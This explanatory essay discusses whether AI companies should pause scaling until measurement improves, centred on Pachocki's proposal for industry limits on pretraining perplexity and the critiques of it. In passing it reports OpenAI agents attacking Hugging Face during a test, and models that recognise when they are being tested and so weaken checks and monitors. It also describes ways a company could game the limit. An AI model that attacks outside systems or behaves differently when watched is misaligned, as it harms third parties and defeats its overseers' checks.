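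The error could also go the other way. METR, the non-profit that measures task lengths, investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. It concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. An advance that used to take a year would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four at the high end, and any safeguard needed before it would have to be ready in that time. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't check them.

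Better measurement would help in both cases. The harder decision is whether to keep training larger models until it arrives.

Measuring while scaling means learning from mistakes, which is reasonable if the mistakes are small and correctable. A company can delete a model that behaves badly in tests, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded or make stolen data secret again. Training and testing a model privately can also cause harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

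The cost of delay also matters, and so does what developers learn during it. In simplified form, halting in order to improve measurement is worthwhile if

r × v × H > D × T

where r is the chance that scaling during the halt would have led to irreversible harm, v is the chance that better measures would enable developers to prevent that harm, H is its size, D is the cost of each month of delay, and T is the number of months. Suppose that D is 1, H is 1,000 and the halt lasts a year. Then r × v must be greater than 1.2 percent. If r is 5 percent, a halt is worthwhile when v is 50 percent but not when it is 10 percent.

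Nobody has reliable values for r or H, a point central to the argument from precaution, but the formula still shows why v matters. Nobody builds the dangerous model during a halt, but if measurement has not improved by the time the halt ends, the harm has only been postponed.

Whether measurement improves during a halt depends on what researchers need to study. Let G be the amount of work needed to measure today's models adequately, h the rate at which researchers do that work during a halt, and m the rate at which they do it while scaling continues. New models also create new work, at a rate s. Then

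time to adequate measurement during a halt = G / h

time to adequate measurement while scaling = G / (m − s)

The second formula applies only if m is greater than s. Otherwise the researchers never catch up. With a gap of 12 units and invented monthly rates, the two policies compare as follows:

| Situation | h | m | s | Halt | Keep scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models are enough to study | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 12 months | 30 months |
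| Researchers need larger models | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60 months | 30 months |
| Researchers need larger models, but new ones arrive too fast | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 60 months | never |

The middle row gives the strongest argument for continuing to scale. If research on measurement requires larger models, a halt would deprive researchers of them, perhaps for years. But the last row shows that this objection to a halt fails if the models arrive faster than anyone can learn to measure them.

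Some evidence suggests that much of the work of improving measurement doesn't need larger models. Researchers have tested hints, fine-tuning and repeated sampling on small or existing models, and Amodei thinks there is almost no end to what we can learn from today's models. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it could. If both are right, developers would get adequate measures sooner by halting than by scaling.

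Checking a forecast about a larger model eventually requires someone to train that model. If a halt is to last "until measurement is adequate", and the test of adequacy is a series of correct forecasts about larger models, nobody can meet that condition without breaking the halt. One way out is to test forecasters on models that companies have already trained but not released. That would show only that the methods work up to the current frontier, so the first step beyond it would still involve some risk. A halt with no condition that anyone can check might never end, or might end whenever a company declared itself ready.

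### Pachocki's proposal

In his OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki calls for companies to compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for loss. He regards pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as the main source of the model's intelligence. He thinks later techniques such as reinforcement learning bring out abilities that pretraining has already created.

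Companies usually keep their pretraining results secret, but OpenAI published its pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. It calculated them on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses aren't comparable with the loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found on general text.

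| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

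The middle column, which doesn't come from OpenAI, uses the formula p = exp(−loss) to convert each loss into a geometric average probability over all the tokens. This average rises by only a few percentage points from one row to the next, but small gains per token compound over a long passage, as they do under exact match. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability of a typical 100-token stretch of code rises by a factor of e^15, or about 3 million.

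OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the results at 0.76. Pachocki says that answers to long-standing questions then began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research, and warns that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

Pachocki therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls,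 partly because models will be better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. He would like a framework for further limits after the first.

OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But Pachocki set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS points out, and he did not call for an immediate halt. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. If companies agreed on a limit and reached it before the milestone, that would be a full halt, because they would have to stop training better models until they met the milestone.

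### Why use a smooth curve as a limit?

Pachocki emphasises that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. This might seem a strange recommendation for a safety measure, since a good measure should surely predict the danger. His reasoning makes sense if we spell it out:

1. As developers reduce loss, their models gain new abilities, and some of these may be dangerous.
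2. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss.
3. Developers can measure the loss itself, and can estimate it before they train a model.
4. Better monitoring would give some protection even against abilities that nobody predicted.
5. So developers should agree on a loss that they will not go below until monitoring is good enough.

Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous metrics to argue that people could predict an ability before it appeared. Pachocki uses one to mark how far developers have gone into unknown territory. Even if such a metric can't show which abilities lie further on, developers could still use it to set a point beyond which they won't scale until they have better tools.

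The proposal is therefore a version of the argument from surprise in which progress is smooth. A critic can't defeat it by showing that loss falls steadily, because Pachocki relies on that. To challenge the second step, the critic would need reliable forecasts of particular abilities. With those forecasts, developers could limit the dangerous abilities and carry on with everything else.

The fourth step also explains why his milestone concerns monitoring rather than measurement. A list of tests covers only the abilities on it. A monitor that reliably caught a model attacking another company's computers could be useful even if nobody had foreseen how the model would do it. No such monitor exists yet, and the proposal gives no reason to expect one by a particular date.

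The argument also requires that models whose loss stays above the limit produce no serious surprises. If developers can find major new abilities without reducing loss, they can stay within the limit and still face the danger. OpenAI's curve gives some reason to worry about this.

### Testing OpenAI's curve with the critique's own tools

OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it had seen both, as Pachocki acknowledges. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the graph each ability would fall. With so few points, almost any list of milestones would look orderly, because the models and the loss both improved over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows lower loss caused them. The model at 0.76 was also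 newer, and other parts of its training may have improved.

The abilities in the table are also scored pass or fail. Solving an open mathematics problem is an extreme case of exact match, because one false step invalidates a proof. Earlier models may have been getting closer without anyone recording it. If OpenAI kept those models' failed attempts, mathematicians could grade them for correct partial steps and see whether progress was sudden at about 0.76. This would be easiest for problems that a later model has solved. The grading would come too late to warn about those problems, but it might show what to look for in others.

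Loss most clearly failed to track ability between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Epoch AI's index of overall capability rose considerably over part of that period. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

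If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below a loss of 0.90, just under GPT-4's, the limit would hardly have constrained OpenAI for most of those three years. The company could have kept to it while building models that reason through long problems. Pachocki lists this weakness himself in the passage that Mint quotes, where he writes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity but leads to "a drastic increase in capabilities".

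He replies that pretraining creates the ability and later training draws it out. GPT-4 could already reason step by step to some extent, which encouraged OpenAI to develop the skill. But even if he is right about where abilities come from, a latent ability may become dangerous only when someone learns how to bring it out. A limit on loss would not control that stage, so developers would have to rely on Pachocki's "other measurements" there.

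The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve, with its long flat stretch and recent fall, is an artifact of the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. The flat stretch also has a plausible real cause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch found OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor. The company was short of chips, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. Less pretraining would lead to little progress on a pretraining metric.

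A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could still have distorted the curve. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose a model's losses on all the tokens in a file add up to 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if the old tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if the new one divides it into 900, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Such a change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the recent fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

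The problem has a known solution, which is to divide by bytes instead of tokens:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

In the example, this comes to 0.32 with either tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might need to report their results in this form.

Some of the differences between models could also be noise, because OpenAI says the held-out data set is small. If losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the average loss has a standard error of 0.02 over 10,000 tokens and 0.002 over a million. Comparisons between models on the same file are usually more precise, because hard tokens tend to be hard for every model. A fall of 0.15 is therefore unlikely to be noise unless the sample is tiny.

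A more important limitation may be that the sample consists of one company's code. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text, and the curve would exaggerate how quickly they were improving in general. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Publishing losses on several kinds of text, with the same tokenizer or in bits per byte, would largely settle whether the curve is misleading in this way.

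### A limit with an unknown floor

Even a flawless curve wouldn't settle where to draw the limit. Loss can't reach zero, because some choices in a text are impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low it can go. This floor, L∞ in the scaling law, affects what any given limit means.

Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.76 and companies agree to stop at 0.70. If the floor is 0.50, reaching that limit removes 23 percent of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.65, it removes 55 percent. With a scaling exponent α of 0.1 and no improvement in methods, reaching the limit would take about 14 times as much compute in the first case and about 2,700 times as much in the second, so the same limit could be one model generation away or many.

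Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, the curve will look flat just when abilities are changing fastest, and evenly spaced limits on perplexity would allow increasingly large jumps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more generally, comparing log-loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. Equal changes in log-loss therefore need not mean equal changes in ability. For the same reason, a sudden bend in OpenAI's curve can't by itself establish that intelligence is accelerating.

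Critics made a similar complaint long before Pachocki's post. A comment in LessWrong's discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* repeats an older remark that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard set of text. That is a strong objection to using perplexity to predict what a model will be able to do, but a weaker objection to a limit designed for people who can't make that prediction.

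### Supporters, rivals and rule-benders

Microsoft provided the first comparison from another company. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*). The figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. This answers the objection that no such comparison is possible, but only for companies that share both the data and the tokenizer. Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that comparisons across the industry would need new test sets.

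Microsoft's result also allows a better test of Pachocki's idea. If loss determines a model's latent abilities, MAI-2 Base should have much the same potential in mathematics and cybersecurity as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Researchers could give both models the same post-training and compare them. A large difference would suggest that a common limit lets some companies develop more dangerous abilities than others.

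Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague, speaking personally, thought it a much better guide than computing power, because AI is speeding up research largely by making better use of the same compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, a legal limit on training compute would not account for the improvement, but a limit on perplexity would, provided that the improvement came in pretraining.

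Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. They are right, since a model can become very good at predicting false statements. But false statements in the training text don't make the score useless as a limit, because predicting them well may take as much ability as predicting true ones.

Cheating is a more serious concern. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each a probability of two in a billion. Its average loss rises by about 0.1, so a model that would otherwise score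 0.70 scores 0.80.

An auditor who looked at the losses token by token would notice this trick at once, but a company might find subtler ones. It could also obey the limit and move its money into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a definite number. They studied a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judged it good but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of measures.

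Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published Anthropic's own pretraining losses, which also fall over time. He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

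Kaplan nevertheless said he was eager to work on shared measures. Two rival companies have now published figures that they would normally hide, and both want to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Neither has committed to stopping at a particular loss.

The companies may not have long to agree on a limit. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, was still close to GPT-4's 0.91, and within about a year OpenAI had a model at 0.76. At that pace, a model would reach 0.70 about five months later, though this is a rough guess from a doubtful curve. By then the companies would need to have agreed on the limit, the monitoring milestone, and someone to check both.
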